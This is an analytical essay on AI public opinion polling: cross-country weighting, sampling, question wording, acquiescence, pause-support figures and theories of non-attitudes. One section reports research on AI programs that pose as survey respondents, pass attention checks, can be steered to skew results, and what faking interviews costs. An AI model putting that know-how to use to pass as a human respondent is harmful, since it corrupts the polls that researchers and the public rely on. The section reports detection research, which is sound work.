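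Many Europeans haven't taken a side on AI. The pollster Mandate surveyed nearly 14,000 people in nine countries. According to an opinion article in Social Europe, between 41% and 45% of respondents in Germany, France, Poland, Italy and Hungary gave a neutral answer or said they didn't know whether AI was good or bad. Half of Americans said AI's effects on society were already negative, compared with 35% in continental Europe. The article concludes that the public wants rules rather than bans, but it gives no figure for how many people would support a ban.

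None of these results can replace a direct question about pace. A Nigerian who expects AI to improve society may want it sooner, or may want it held back until it is safe enough to do so. In most of the seven countries in the conjoint experiment, respondents leaned toward seeing AI as an opportunity, but respondents overall still preferred safety.

The Collective Intelligence Project, an organisation that gathers public views on AI, runs the Global Dialogues, in which participants answer questions online, write down their reasons and vote on what others have written. Its *2025 Global Dialogues Index* covers seven rounds with more than 6,000 people in 70 countries, and calls the participants in each round "a representative sample of the globe". It reports how people use AI, whether they trust it and what they expect from it. The best-known result is that 58% trust AI chatbots more than their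 elected representatives.

That description of the sample is hard to accept. The Collective Intelligence Project's *Built on Shared Knowledge*, which covers an eighth survey round of 1,041 people in 64 countries, is more careful and says the survey is not a nationally representative poll. Participants came through Prolific, a website that pays people to take part in studies, and 67% were under 35. With an average of 16 people per country, no national result means much. And 98% of participants came across AI at least once a week, while in the median country Pew surveyed, 14% of adults had never heard or read anything about it.

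The dialogues are more useful for finding out how people reason. When asked what they would want for their community if AI automated many jobs, 57% chose free public services and 10% chose cash. But 67% wanted a global AI fund to send cash straight to people. A poll with only one of these questions would have given a misleading picture. The Collective Intelligence Project suspects that people want public services but don't trust governments to provide them, and 56% said they distrusted their own government.

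### How to add countries together

Suppose pollsters ask about a pause in three countries. Support is 40% in a country of 1,400 million people, 70% in one of 340 million and 75% in one of 70 million. The average by country is

(40 + 70 + 75) / 3 ≈ 62%

The average by person counts each country in proportion to its population:

(0.40 × 1,400 + 0.70 × 340 + 0.75 × 70) / 1,810 ≈ 47%

A supporter of the pause could accurately report that average support across the countries is 62%, while an opponent could just as accurately report that most people in those countries don't support it. The median, which Pew uses, is 70%. The median is little affected by one unusual country, but it doesn't account for population.

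Averages that count each country equally are common because pollsters usually interview about the same number of people in each country. Ipsos interviewed about 1,000 people in Belgium and 1,000 in India for Google, so in its 21-country average a Belgian counts for more than a hundred times as much as an Indian. The conjoint experiment's seven samples are also nearly equal in size. Weighting each country by its population would have given China and India almost four fifths of the total weight and reduced the gap in favour of safety from 12 points to about five.

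An average by country describes opinion in a typical country, while an average by person describes opinion across the countries' combined population. Pollsters can reasonably publish either if they say which it is. Neither average can show whether each person or each state should count equally in a decision.

### Who and what the surveys miss

Weighting cannot make up for leaving a country out of a survey. China, which has about a sixth of the world's people, is missing from Pew's 25 countries, Public First's 15 and the Google survey's 21. The conjoint experiment includes China but only one African country, and none in the Middle East or Southeast Asia.

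Online surveys also miss some people within the countries they cover. In the conjoint experiment, 58% of the Indian respondents had a degree or expected to get one. Weighting can't fully correct for leaving out people who have never been online. Stanford HAI gives a similar warning about the Melbourne study, whose Nigerian respondents were disproportionately urban and educated. Pew avoided much of this problem by interviewing people face to face in ten countries, including India. Only 14% there had heard a lot about AI.

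Differences in method can also look like differences between countries. For the Google survey, Ipsos drew its American sample from a probability panel. In other countries it used opt-in panels and "river" sampling, which recruits people as they browse the web. Any difference between the American and Mexican results therefore partly reflects how Ipsos found respondents.

Translation also makes answers harder to compare. The everyday words for safety in German (*Sicherheit*) and Chinese (*anquan*) also mean security, so a question about AI safety may make some respondents think of crime or national defence. Lundgren and Tallberg reduced the ambiguity by asking about people's safety against AI harms. People in different countries also use rating scales differently. Chinese respondents rated every kind of proposal higher than others did, which the researchers attributed to response habits. Asking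 people to choose between two proposals removes that effect, but agree-or-disagree questions like those in the AI Monitor don't, so the high levels of agreement in some countries may partly reflect a general tendency to agree.

Respondents in China may also worry about who will see their answers. They had the strongest preference for government over company rules and were the only ones to prefer national to international rules, both of which fit the state's emphasis on central control. These answers could reflect caution, but they could equally be sincere. Choosing between AI proposals is far less dangerous than criticising a leader, and a choice between bundles of features doesn't clearly expose anyone as a dissenter. Censorship probably has more effect before people take the survey, by limiting what they read about AI and their government's handling of it, which can shape even honest answers.

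### Is there a world opinion?

There is some good evidence for a world opinion on AI. Support for regulation was above the midpoint in all seven countries of the conjoint experiment, which range from liberal democracies to a one-party state, and the 47-country study found majorities in favor almost everywhere. This suggests that the desire for regulation isn't limited to anxious Western publics. Differences between countries don't rule out a world opinion. Indians differ from one another in language, religion and income, yet people still speak of Indian opinion. Governments and AI companies already make claims about what the world wants, and even a flawed survey can provide evidence against those claims.

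The critics' best reply is that the agreement is broad because the question is vague. A Chinese official and a British privacy campaigner could both accept that "AI requires regulation" while wanting opposite things. National polls also have a settled rule that each adult counts once, whereas a world figure can move from a majority to a minority when the pollster changes the weights. The safety results are less sensitive to weighting than most, since the gap stays positive under either method, though at five points it is no longer large.

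It is fair to say that most people in a wide range of countries want AI regulated. The evidence about pace comes mainly from Americans, so it doesn't show that the world wants AI to slow down. The claim that the world wants a common set of rules is weaker still, because respondents in China preferred national rules and those in the United States, the other leading AI power, were indifferent.

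## How samples and question wording change the answer

In June 2026, the AI Policy Institute asked likely voters two questions about temporarily banning AI systems more powerful than today's. Both described the ban almost identically, but 63% chose it when the alternative was no regulation and 21% when the alternative was safety rules. Faults in a sample rarely move a result by 42 points, but they are harder to spot, because readers mostly have to trust the sample while they can judge a question's wording for themselves.

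### Volunteers and careless respondents

The AI Policy Institute recruited its 1,007 respondents from opt-in panels through Cint Exchange, a marketplace for survey participants. Its *AI Crosstabs* (2026) lists only 55 Hispanic respondents. Weighting doubled their share from 5.5% to 11%, but it added no information about Hispanic voters who would never join a paid panel. The margin of error for this group alone is at least 13 points. For the full sample, the published margin of 4.2 points implies a design effect of about 1.85, so the survey is roughly as precise as a simple random sample of 540.

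The institute also weighted by gender, education, age and 2024 vote. None of these adjustments corrects for panel members being people who answer online surveys for money. *Public opinion trends in American society* notes that people on opt-in panels tend to take more surveys than people on probability panels, and that such professional respondents may differ from everyone else. If they use AI more than most people, opt-in polls may understate how worried Americans are, since heavy users expect less harm from AI.

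In 2023 the institute paid YouGov to repeat some of its questions word for word, and it reports that the results were close. But YouGov's panel is also made up of volunteers, so the comparison couldn't reveal an error that both panels share.

Some respondents don't read the questions, and random answers make large majorities look smaller and unpopular views look more common. The institute included attention checks and gave less weight to people who failed them. Suppose a tenth of the remaining respondents picked one of three answers at random. A published result of 78%, 8% and 14% would then correspond to about 83%, 5% and 12% among people who paid attention.

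### AI programs that answer surveys

A newer worry is that some survey respondents are AI programs. Westwood (2025), in *The Potential Existential Threat of Large Language Models to Online Survey Research*, built one that answered as an invented person and kept its answers consistent. It passed 99.8% of 6,000 attention checks, and Westwood could instruct it to push a poll's results in a chosen direction.

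Rothschild, Barari and colleagues (2026), in *Reply to Westwood*, object that Westwood's study shows only that a program can complete a survey once somebody gives it the link. To distort polls on a large scale, the program's owner would have to keep many believable panel accounts going while the panel company looked for suspicious patterns across surveys. Westwood didn't test that. One of the reply's five authors works for Prolific, which sells access to survey participants, and another used to advise it.

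Estimates of how often AI writes survey responses vary widely. Retraction Watch's *Are AI chatbots infiltrating online survey data?* describes a Prolific-funded study in which fewer than 1% of about 4,800 responses from 12 companies contained text that a human probably didn't write. The figure was about 16% on Amazon's Mechanical Turk. Westwood pointed to Prolific's financial stake and said outside researchers couldn't check the results because the company hadn't given them its detection tool. The study's lead author thinks bad answers from humans are a bigger problem than AI.

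Zhang, Walatka and colleagues (2026), in *Estimating the threat of AI-agent responding across online survey platforms*, found higher rates. They tried their tests on 211 people in person and kept five that humans rarely failed. Only 2.4% of those people failed any of them, compared with 6% of respondents on Prolific, 20% on Qualtrics and 41% on Mechanical Turk. The figure was 12% on Cint Theorem, a platform from the company that supplied the AI Policy Institute's respondents, but that is only 9 people out of 76. Some of those who failed were probably humans who had pasted in text or looked up answers.

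The suspect responses rated using AI to fill in surveys as more acceptable than other responses did. Removing them cut Mechanical Turk's average rating from 2.33 to 1.22, close to the in-person average. If AI programs also give more favourable answers about AI in general, those answers would make the public look less worried than it is.

Fake respondents would distort small percentages more than large ones. The Data for Progress poll found 68% support for Sanders and Casar's bill. If a tenth of its respondents were fake and all of them supported the bill, support among the real ones would still be 64%. On the same assumptions, the share who told YouGov that a superintelligence would kill everyone could fall from 22% to 13%.

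One program escaped detection in tests by Zhang and colleagues, but its designer knew the tests in advance. It cost $6.23 per survey to run, while participants earned $1. That would deter anyone doing it for the money but might not stop someone who wanted to change a poll's result, since a hundred fake interviews would cost about $620 if the accounts got past the panel company.

Real people also use AI to answer survey questions. In *Hybrid Panels* (2026), 6% of Prolific participants said they used it to generate responses or choose answers, and 73% said they didn't use it at all. Rates seem to be higher when people have to write. *Artificial-Intelligence-Mediated Contamination in Online Research* puts reported use at nearly a third in text-heavy tasks, and *Recognising and mitigating LLM Pollution in online behavioural research* describes a pilot study in which 45% of participants tried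 to copy or paste on a page with an open question. People can answer most poll questions about AI with a click, so the 6% figure is probably the better guide to AI use in those polls, although some people may not admit to using it.

Probability panels are less exposed to fake respondents because the pollster chooses whom to invite. Pew Research Center and AP-NORC both used such panels, so their results don't depend on volunteers. Pew found that 63% of Americans think AI is moving too fast, and AP-NORC found 64%.

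### Agreeing with whatever the pollster says

Some people tend to agree with any statement a pollster reads them, which survey researchers call acquiescence. The Public Citizen memo cites an Ipsos poll from March 2026 in which 66% of Americans agreed that AI development needs to slow down and 76% agreed that people need to keep up with it. If the same people answered both questions, at least 42% agreed with both. Someone can consistently dislike the pace and still feel obliged to keep up. But a pollster who had asked only the second question could have reported that Americans were eager to adopt AI.

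The AI Policy Institute's highest figures come from questions of this kind, whose full wordings appear in its *AI Toplines* (2026). Besides the 82% who wanted proof of control before companies build smarter-than-human AI, 86% agreed that the most powerful systems should have a guaranteed "off switch". In addition, 84% agreed with a statement that there is "a serious risk of losing control of these systems" and that Congress should address it. A respondent who doubted the risk but didn't mind Congress looking into it had no accurate answer to choose.

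Pollsters can measure acquiescence, the habit of agreeing with statements, by giving a randomly chosen half of the sample the opposite statement. The institute's questionnaire has no reversed statements, so its results can't show how much of the 82% to 86% comes from acquiescence.

### The number and order of answers

Blue Rose Research (2026) asked 6,594 people how they felt about "the current pace" of AI, in nearly the same words YouGov used two months later. In the Blue Rose poll, 57% said it was too fast, compared with 71% in YouGov's. Blue Rose also offered "not sure" as an answer, which 15% chose. Excluding those people raises its figure to 67%, so the extra answer probably explains about ten points of the 14-point gap.

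Leaving out a middle answer has a similar effect, because people who think the pace is fine have no obvious answer when a poll asks only whether AI development should slow down or speed up. *AI policy insights from the AIMS survey* reports that in 2023, 49% of respondents thought AI development was too fast, 30% thought the pace was fine and 19% were uncertain. It cites an AI Policy Institute poll in which 72% favoured slowing down and 8% favoured speeding up.

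A middle answer can also attract many people. In June 2026, Pew Research Center (2026) found that 52% of Americans were more concerned than excited about AI in daily life, 9% were more excited than concerned, and 37% felt both equally. The AI Policy Institute offered "totally neutral" as its middle answer, and only 19% chose it, perhaps because people with mixed feelings don't consider themselves neutral.

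People may also favour whichever answer comes first. To guard against this, Pew Research Center varied whether "more jobs" or "fewer jobs" came first when it asked about AI's effect on employment, and kept "not sure" at the end. The AI Policy Institute says it used neutral ordering, but its published questionnaire lists the winning approach second in all ten questions that asked respondents to choose between two approaches to reviewing or regulating AI. If respondents saw that order and preferred the first option, as they did in the seven-country experiment, the institute's majorities would be too small.

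### One survey, several alternatives

The AI Policy Institute described three policies. Under "no regulation", AI's users would be responsible for illegal activity and its producers would face no new rules. Under "regulatory guardrails", companies would have to build safeguards into their models to stop people from making bioweapons with AI and to keep AI under human control. Under "ban", which is really a pause, more powerful systems would be illegal "for the time being", until research had proved them safe.

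The institute compared these policies in pairs and did the same with three policies on local data centres.

| Choice offered | First option | Second option | Not sure |
|---|---|---|---|
| No regulation, or guardrails | 8% | 78% | 14% |
| No regulation, or a temporary ban | 17% | 63% | 19% |
| A temporary ban, or guardrails | 21% | 66% | 13% |
| Data centres without AI rules, or no new ones | 21% | 57% | 22% |
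| Data centres without AI rules, or with guardrails | 6% | 73% | 20% |
| No new data centres, or data centres with guardrails | 38% | 47% | 15% |

In both sets of answers, guardrails beat the temporary ban and the ban beat no rules, so the results are consistent with a single ranking and don't show that voters were confused. Both figures for the ban are therefore sound, but they come from different comparisons. Most voters would choose a pause over no regulation, but most would also choose guardrails over a pause.

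The guardrails had an advantage, though, because the AI Policy Institute described them by what they would achieve, as if they were sure to work. Many supporters of a pause want one because nobody yet knows how to build reliable protections against loss of control, but respondents never had to consider that the guardrails might fail. An opponent of regulation could also complain that the "no regulation" option mentioned no benefits. The institute says its central questions "presented regulation with the counterargument attached", but the three comparisons of no regulation, guardrails and a ban contain no counterargument.

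Other questions in the survey do include counterarguments. When respondents read that critics feared too much government influence over companies and slower American AI development, 59% supported government safety testing. After reading similar objections, 71% supported a bill to require companies to test their most powerful systems before release. The wording also affected which party was more supportive. Republicans were nine points more likely than Democrats to support testing by "government experts", but Democrats were 12 points more likely to choose safety review over a focus on "AI opportunity". Some Democrats may have been less willing to support government testing because of who currently runs the government.

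The best evidence on wording comes from split-sample experiments, in which the pollster randomly assigns each respondent one version of a question. The AI Policy Institute says it tested several subjects this way. It doesn't label any question in its published results as part of such an experiment, though it does mark questions that only some respondents received. If everyone answered every version, the earlier questions could have influenced answers to the later ones. Before respondents compared the ban to guardrails, they had read several warnings about bioweapons and cyberattacks.

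Earlier comparisons suggest that small changes in wording matter less than changing the alternative offered. In 2023, YouGov found between 58% and 61% support for a pause on some kinds of AI development, depending on how it framed the question. The institute also asked a more detailed version of its 2023 question about slowing down. Support for slowing down was 72% in both versions, but support for speeding up rose from 8% to 15% in the more detailed one, so the extra detail seems to have led some undecided people to see a case for speeding up.

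### Loaded descriptions and missing costs

Questions that don't mention a tradeoff tend to produce large majorities. Demand Progress' *2025 Nationwide Online Generational Survey of (n2000) Adults* (2025) found that 76% wanted AI companies to prove their systems safe before releasing them, and 12% didn't. In the same survey, 54% chose more government oversight "even if it means slower AI progress", 23% chose faster progress with less oversight, and 23% were unsure. The two questions cover different policies, so the mention of slower progress can't explain the whole drop from 76% to 54%.

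Gallup's question also mentioned slower development, and 80% of respondents still chose safety. But it asked about keeping rules for "AI safety and data security", while Demand Progress asked about more "government oversight", which probably appeals to fewer people.

Some descriptions leave little doubt about which answer the sponsor prefers. Demand Progress asked whether Congress should protect AI companies from liability for unintended harm, "for instance helping someone build or use a biological or chemical weapon". Only 20% chose protection, but the result might have been different if the example had been bad tax advice.

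Pollsters can also include a reason to agree in the statement itself. Common Sense Media's *New Poll Reveals Strong Bipartisan Opposition to Proposed Ban* reports that 50% of Republicans opposed a plan to stop states from regulating AI, but 68% agreed that Congress shouldn't block state laws because doing so could weaken protections for children online. People who answer the second question may be expressing a view about children more than about which level of government should regulate AI.

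### The poll on the Sanders and Casar bill

Sanders and Casar announced their bill on 3 September 2026, and Data for Progress published its poll the following week. Common Dreams reports that 68% of likely voters supported the proposal to temporarily pause advanced AI and permanently prohibit superintelligent programs, while 25% opposed it. Support was 72% among Democrats and 63% among Republicans. The article paraphrases the question, so readers can't tell whether respondents saw the sponsors' names, arguments against the bill or what it might cost.

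Respondents were reacting to an outline of the ban. Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* (2026) appeared on 23 September, two weeks after the poll. The first article describes the ban as covering programs that can surpass human cognition and resist being shut down. The sponsors' summary, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*, describes a much broader ban, covering AI that can "match or exceed" human performance across a broad range of tasks, or that someone could easily modify to do so. This would include a system that only equalled people and always switched off when told to.

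The summary also includes a "corporate death penalty", which usually means dissolving a company, and a new cabinet-level agency to supervise the destruction of any superintelligence. Some of the 68% might have hesitated over these provisions.

Supporters can fairly reply that polls on legislation always rely on short descriptions, and that voters can judge a bill's aims without studying its definitions. A 43-point lead would also survive many respondents changing their minds. A more serious problem is that respondents could only support or oppose the package, with no milder option. The 68% who supported it is close to the 63% who preferred the AI Policy Institute's temporary ban to no regulation, and far above the 21% who preferred that ban to guardrails.

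### Questions that mention China

Mentioning China doesn't seem to have increased support for faster AI development in two Fox News polls, although opponents of slower development often say it would. Balara reports that in December 2025, when the question mentioned China, 8 in 10 voters chose a careful approach over moving fast to stay ahead of countries like China. In May 2026, Fox News asked about priorities for regulation without mentioning China. *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports that 80% chose protecting the public and 19% chose promoting innovation. The wording of the two questions also differed in other ways.

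Pew Research Center's *What Americans think about the global AI race* (2026) reports a June survey of 3,488 adults, in which 43% said it was extremely or very important for the United States to lead the world in AI. Another 34% called it somewhat important, and 22% said it was not too important or not important at all. Adding the first two groups gives 77%, almost the same as the 79% in Gallup's survey who considered an American lead important. Both the 43% and the 77% are accurate, but citing only the 43% makes the two surveys seem to disagree.

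The Pew and Fox News results are compatible, because Pew didn't ask respondents to give anything up for American leadership. If both polls had questioned the same people, at least 23% would have considered American leadership very important and still preferred a careful approach. Some may believe that careful development is the best way to stay ahead. Others may not have thought that caution would let China overtake the United States, since Fox News didn't say so. In Pew's survey, 36% thought China was already more advanced and 12% thought the United States was.

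Earlier polling reported by TIME also found that a large majority of voters were sceptical of the argument for racing ahead of China without regulation. None of these questions covered the hardest version of the choice, in which the United States stops and China definitely doesn't.

When the AI Policy Institute asked about shared international safety standards, it told respondents that opponents say such agreements could slow American progress while China carries on without restrictions. Overall, 55% were in favour and 26% were opposed, while support among Republicans was 49%. Fox News found voters almost evenly divided in May, with 51% in favour of coordinating with other countries on AI regulation and 49% in favour of acting alone. International cooperation is much less popular than safety rules at home, which is a problem for supporters of a pause who want other countries to join it.

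An argument about rivals doesn't always reduce support that far. In a University of Maryland survey on autonomous weapons, majorities found the arguments against a treaty convincing, including that restraint could give enemies an advantage. But larger majorities found the arguments in favour convincing, and 74% ended up supporting a treaty to ban such weapons. Their support may reflect particular unease about machines that kill, so it's weak evidence of support for a pause on advanced AI.

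### Do campaign groups get the answers they pay for?

ITIF, the think tank that called one set of AI polls propaganda, is right that sponsors have a motive. The AI Policy Institute's *Battleground Voters Want AI Guardrails* (2026) says the institute exists to teach the public and policymakers about the urgent need for oversight and has a sister organisation for advocacy. A sponsor can ask about an off switch without mentioning any drawbacks, describe its preferred policy as if it will succeed, and put the 86% result at the top of the report, all without falsifying anything.

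The AI Policy Institute also overstates some of its results. In a heading in its June report, it claims that every oversight measure it tested "clears 65%" among Republicans, but its own figures include 62% for required review and 61% for government-led standards. Readers can spot this discrepancy only because the institute published every question and answer.

Campaigners reply that news organisations and universities find majorities in the same direction. Fox News, whose audience leans Republican, found 80% in favour of caution, and 68% of respondents to the Annenberg Public Policy Center survey said the government had done too little to regulate AI. Advocacy groups also do not always report the highest figures. Blue Rose's 57% for "too fast" is lower than Pew's 63%, and Demand Progress's 54% for oversight at the cost of speed is lower than Gallup's 80%.

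That reply is convincing on whether most Americans favour caution, but not on how strongly they favour it or whether they want a pause. Independent pollsters can also overlook the same problems in a question that a sponsor would. Fox News's question gave no downside to a "careful approach" beyond giving up rapid progress, and most people like to think of themselves as careful. On a pause, the best independent figure is Quinnipiac's 30%, less than half the support Data for Progress found for the bill. The Future of Life Institute itself called for more studies by independent researchers in *Americans want regulation or prohibition of superhuman AI*.

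### Which results hold up

Americans prefer safety over speed in both random samples and opt-in panels, whether or not the question mentions China, and when it mentions slower progress. The size of that preference is less certain, since oversight led faster progress by only a little more than two to one in Demand Progress's survey, a much smaller margin than in Gallup's. Support for government testing or review of advanced AI is also fairly stable, at 59% to 78% across the AI Policy Institute's eight questions, several of which included objections.

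"Too fast" is the most common answer to every version of the question about the pace of AI development, but whether a clear majority chooses it depends partly on how easily respondents can say they don't know. Gold reported that only half of voters chose it in September 2026. Support for international cooperation is close enough to half that different wording could turn a majority into a minority.

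Support for a pause varies most, from 21% to 68%. The high figures come from questions that only let people accept or reject a pause, and the low ones from questions that also offered safety rules or a slowdown. Anyone who cites one of these figures should therefore say what other options respondents had.

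## Whether people hold settled views on AI that a poll can find

A poll answer doesn't always reflect an opinion, which here means a view the person held before the interview and would give again a month later if nothing had happened to change it. Someone who has never thought about the pace of AI development can still pick "too fast", perhaps to avoid looking ignorant or to support a political side. Survey researchers call such an answer a non-attitude. If most of the 64% who told AP-NORC that AI is developing too quickly were giving non-attitudes, the figure would be a poor guide to what Americans think, even though it counted their answers accurately.

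### Answers that change between interviews

The idea comes from the American political scientist Philip Converse, who in 1964 analysed interviews with the same voters in 1956, 1958 and 1960. On a typical policy question, about 13 people in 20 took the same side in two successive interviews. Coin flips would have produced 10 in 20. Suppose a share s of respondents hold a fixed view and everyone else flips a coin each time. The share who take the same side twice is then

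s + (1 − s) / 2

which equals 0.65 when s is 0.3. On this simple model, only three people in ten had a real opinion on the typical question. Converse thought members of Congress would repeat themselves about 18 times in 20, which would make s 0.8.

Converse found that voters' first answers predicted their third answers as well as their second answers did. If voters had been changing their minds in response to events, their second answers should have been the better predictor. The coin-flip model fitted the answers almost perfectly on whether government or private business should run things like housing and electric power. It fitted other questions less well, which leaves room for some real changes of mind. Answers about jobs and racial discrimination were steadier than answers about foreign aid. People who had brought up a subject unprompted also gave much steadier answers to the same questions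 about it, so bad questions weren't the whole explanation.

Steady poll totals don't show whether individuals hold settled views on AI, because people who answered by flipping a coin would also produce the same totals every year. In Ipsos' AI Monitor, according to Stanford HAI, 11% of respondents in both 2024 and 2025 thought AI was very likely to replace their job within five years, and 56% in both years thought it not likely. To find out whether individual views are stable, pollsters have to interview the same people again and count how many switched in each direction. Annenberg interviewed many of the same people twice in 2026, but the rise it found in opposition to local data centres is a net change, which doesn't show how many people moved the other way.

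The published results rule out the possibility that most people answered at random. When Gallup made people choose between safety rules and faster development, only 9% chose speed. People answering at random would have chosen each side equally often, so they can't have made up more than about 18% of the sample. That leaves at least 71% who chose safety for some reason other than chance. Because random answers would have made the majority for safety smaller, critics who attribute that majority to people without opinions would have to argue that those people mostly lean toward safety.

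### Opinions about a law that never existed

Some people give pollsters an opinion even when they don't have one. George Bishop and his colleagues at the University of Cincinnati asked Americans whether Congress should repeal the Public Affairs Act of 1975, which did not exist. A third of respondents took a side, according to *Vanity Fair* (2019), a university news item about Bishop's work. Bishop called these answers "pseudo-opinions" and blamed them on social pressure. When interviewers first explicitly offered people the option of saying they had no opinion, only about one in ten took a side.

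The Huffington Post and YouGov later repeated the experiment. In a version that told people the president's position, Republicans were over ten times more likely than Democrats to disagree with him. Respondents knew nothing about the act and answered based on what they thought of the president.

AI is far more familiar than an invented law. Stanford HAI reports that 47% of American adults had heard "a lot" about AI in 2025, up from 26% in 2022. But Bishop's result is relevant to questions about particular bills. Data for Progress published its poll on the Sanders and Casar bill the week after the sponsors announced the bill, so most respondents probably knew little about it beyond the pollster's description.

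Something similar happens with real laws. *Measuring Opinions vs. Non-Opinions* describes survey experiments about the USA Patriot Act, the surveillance law Congress passed after the attacks of 11 September 2001. Small changes in wording greatly altered how many people appeared to support the law, because respondents who knew little about it looked for clues in the question. The law had been in the news for years, so news coverage alone doesn't give people a settled view of a policy's contents.

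### Mixed feelings

People who give unstable answers may still have thoughts about the subject. In *A Simple Theory of the Survey Response*, Zaller and Feldman (1992) proposed that most people have conflicting ideas about most political issues and answer pollsters using whichever ideas come to mind first. If so, the same person can give different answers a month apart without having guessed either time.

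A person might have ten thoughts about AI, six of which favour slowing down and four of which don't. If they answer a poll based on whichever thought comes to mind, and each is equally likely to, they will say "too fast" 60% of the time. A poll of a thousand such people would report that about 60% think AI is moving too fast and 40% don't, although all of them have the same mixed view and none has made up their mind. The 60% would still measure the balance of their thoughts.

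Mixed feelings about AI are common. In Pew's June 2026 survey, 37% of Americans were as excited as they were concerned. Stanford HAI reports that in India, concern about AI rose by 14 points between 2024 and 2025, while excitement rose by two. If people answer polls based on the thoughts that come to mind most easily, the news and the earlier questions in a survey can change the result. It would also mean that a large majority could shrink quickly if people began hearing more about AI's benefits, even if they never forgot the risks.

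### Errors that cancel and errors that don't

In 1992 the political scientists Benjamin Page and Robert Shapiro published the best-known defence of polls. They compared answers to identically worded questions over time and found that the public's collective policy preferences were quite stable, and meaningful even when individual answers were erratic. Someone who leans towards caution on AI will sometimes give an answer that favours speed, but in a large sample errors in each direction roughly cancel out. Defenders of polls add that people can reach a view that suits their own values by taking cues from sources they trust, without studying the policy themselves.

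This defence depends on the errors being independent. Everyone in a poll gets the same question, and many respondents have seen the same headlines, so a loaded phrase or a frightening story can push thousands of answers in the same direction, and interviewing more people doesn't correct that. In the Huffington Post experiment, Republicans' errors mostly went in the same direction, so a poll with more Republicans in its sample would have produced a different total.

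The poll results on caution hold up fairly well against the objection that people have no settled views on AI, because they don't depend on one wording or one sponsor. Years of alarming coverage could still have influenced all of them, but people form many of their political opinions from the news, and a view formed that way can still be settled.

### Whether opinions count equally

In *Public Opinion and Public Opinion Polling*, Blumer argued against counting isolated individuals equally, even if their answers were valid. In his view, a legislator has to judge how much support each organised group has and how much trouble it could cause. A poll can't show whether a respondent is an archbishop or a travelling labourer, or whether respondents will act on their opinions.

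Blumer argued that sampling separate individuals suits elections because voters do act separately and with equal weight, so pollsters' success in predicting elections doesn't show that the method suits anything else. He regarded the view that public opinion *ought* to count everyone equally as a dubious proposal for social reform, though he allowed that a count of individuals might serve as a "corrective supplement" to the ordinary process.

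His objection explains how two thirds of Americans can say AI is moving too fast without Congress slowing it down. It is a less convincing reason to ignore what they say, since a poll can still correct lobbyists' claims about how much public support they have.

Blumer asked whether people will act on their opinions, which depends partly on salience, meaning how much an issue matters to them compared with other issues. Questions about AI are a poor test of salience because the pollster has already raised the subject. Pollsters usually measure it by asking people to name the country's most important problem in their own words. Public First's international question about top concerns came closer to this than most AI polls, but it covered the next five years, which may favour a new technology over existing problems.

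Converse used the term "issue public" for the people who care enough about a subject to form a real opinion. For AI in the United States, that group is probably much smaller than the majority who say AI is developing too fast, since far fewer people say AI hurts their own lives or worry about losing their jobs to it. Those answers don't directly measure how much people care about AI, though, because people can care a great deal about harm to others.

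### Bourdieu's three objections

The French sociologist Bourdieu argued in *Public Opinion Does Not Exist* (1973) that polls rest on three false assumptions: that everyone can have an opinion, that all opinions have the same value, and that people agree on which questions are worth asking. He accepted that people have inclinations, but he reserved the word "opinion" for a position that someone has put into words and tries to keep coherent. He denied that poll percentages add up to such an opinion.

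Bourdieu challenged the first assumption by pointing to the people who don't answer. In French surveys, women were less likely than men to answer, and the gap widened as questions became more political. Less educated people skipped more questions that required knowledge, but all social classes answered moral questions, such as whether to punish children, at similar rates.

In 2025, the Civic Health and Institutions Project asked people in all 50 states whether the federal government would go too far in regulating AI or not far enough. About a third were not sure, according to Stanford HAI's charts. The share was 38% among people with no more than a high school education and 28% among college graduates. It was 37% among people with incomes below $30,000 and 26% among those with incomes of $100,000 or more. Leaving out the unsure would therefore give richer and better-educated people more influence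 over the result. Far fewer people were unsure when Pew asked about the pace of AI development and Gallup asked about safety and speed. Perhaps those questions seem closer to moral ones, which people feel able to answer without special knowledge.

Bourdieu's case against the second assumption resembles Blumer's. He said an education minister responds to phone calls and visits from influential people, whose opinion is already "mobilised". He also said polls describe opinion well in calm periods but fail to predict it in a crisis, when people have to choose between organised groups. So even an accurate poll on pausing AI development may be a poor guide to what Americans would demand after a serious AI accident. His argument shows that some opinions have more political force than others, but it leaves open whether they should.

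The third assumption is the hardest to defend for AI polls. Bourdieu and his colleagues found that French polling institutes had asked more than 200 questions about education since the protests of May 1968, compared with fewer than 20 between 1960 and 1963. The institutes often asked whether politics belonged in secondary schools and rarely asked whether to change the curriculum. Bourdieu concluded that the questions reflected the worries of people in power. Many questions about AI likewise concern the disputes of politicians and companies, such as the race with China or whether Congress should override state laws.

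Academic researchers also bring their own concerns. *Perceptions of AI Across Sectors* (Biały, Elliot and Meckin, 2025) reviewed 251 studies of public attitudes. The word "trust" appeared more than 100 times per paper on average, although only around a tenth of the papers focused on it. The largest group, 99 studies, asked about AI in general. Yet people tend to be more supportive when AI assists humans, as in medical diagnosis, and more sceptical when it replaces human judgement or threatens civil liberties. The review found almost no empirical studies of artificial general intelligence, a common name for AI that can match people across most mental tasks.

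When respondents say that "AI" is developing too fast, they may be thinking of fake videos, a chatbot at work or a system that nobody can control. A pollster can describe advanced AI first, as Bryson Gillette did, but respondents' answers will then be based partly on ideas they got from the description.

### Experts and the public

AI experts expect much more good from AI than the public does, and some people take this gap to mean that public worry comes from ignorance. For a 2025 report, Pew Research Center surveyed 5,410 American adults and 1,013 experts, whom it found among authors and presenters at AI conferences. The table gives the shares, as reported by Stanford HAI, who expected AI to have a positive effect over the next 20 years.

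| Area | Experts | Public |
|---|---|---|
| Medical care | 84% | 44% |
| How people do their jobs | 73% | 23% |
| The economy | 69% | 21% |
| School education | 61% | 24% |
| Personal relationships | 22% | 7% |
| Elections | 11% | 9% |

The public's worry about AI doesn't seem to come from overestimating it. In forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute collected and Stanford HAI describes, experts and the public agreed only 9% of the time on questions about AI's capabilities, and when they disagreed, the public usually expected slower progress. The typical member of the public thought generative AI would assist with 10% of American work hours by 2030, while the typical expert said 18%. If people came to expect progress as fast as experts do, some might want even more caution.

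People who work on AI aren't uniformly optimistic either. In *Do as I Say, Not as You Do*, Loakman and Lin (2026) compared 76 academics and industry professionals in AI with 212 members of the public. They found that 83% of the public and 46% of the practitioners thought AI's present effect on society was negative, and 51% of the practitioners expected a negative effect in future. The respondents were volunteers, mostly European, recruited through university mailing lists, social media and a survey-exchange site, so the percentages don't represent any country's population. They do suggest that the optimism of the conference authors Pew surveyed may not extend to everyone in the field.

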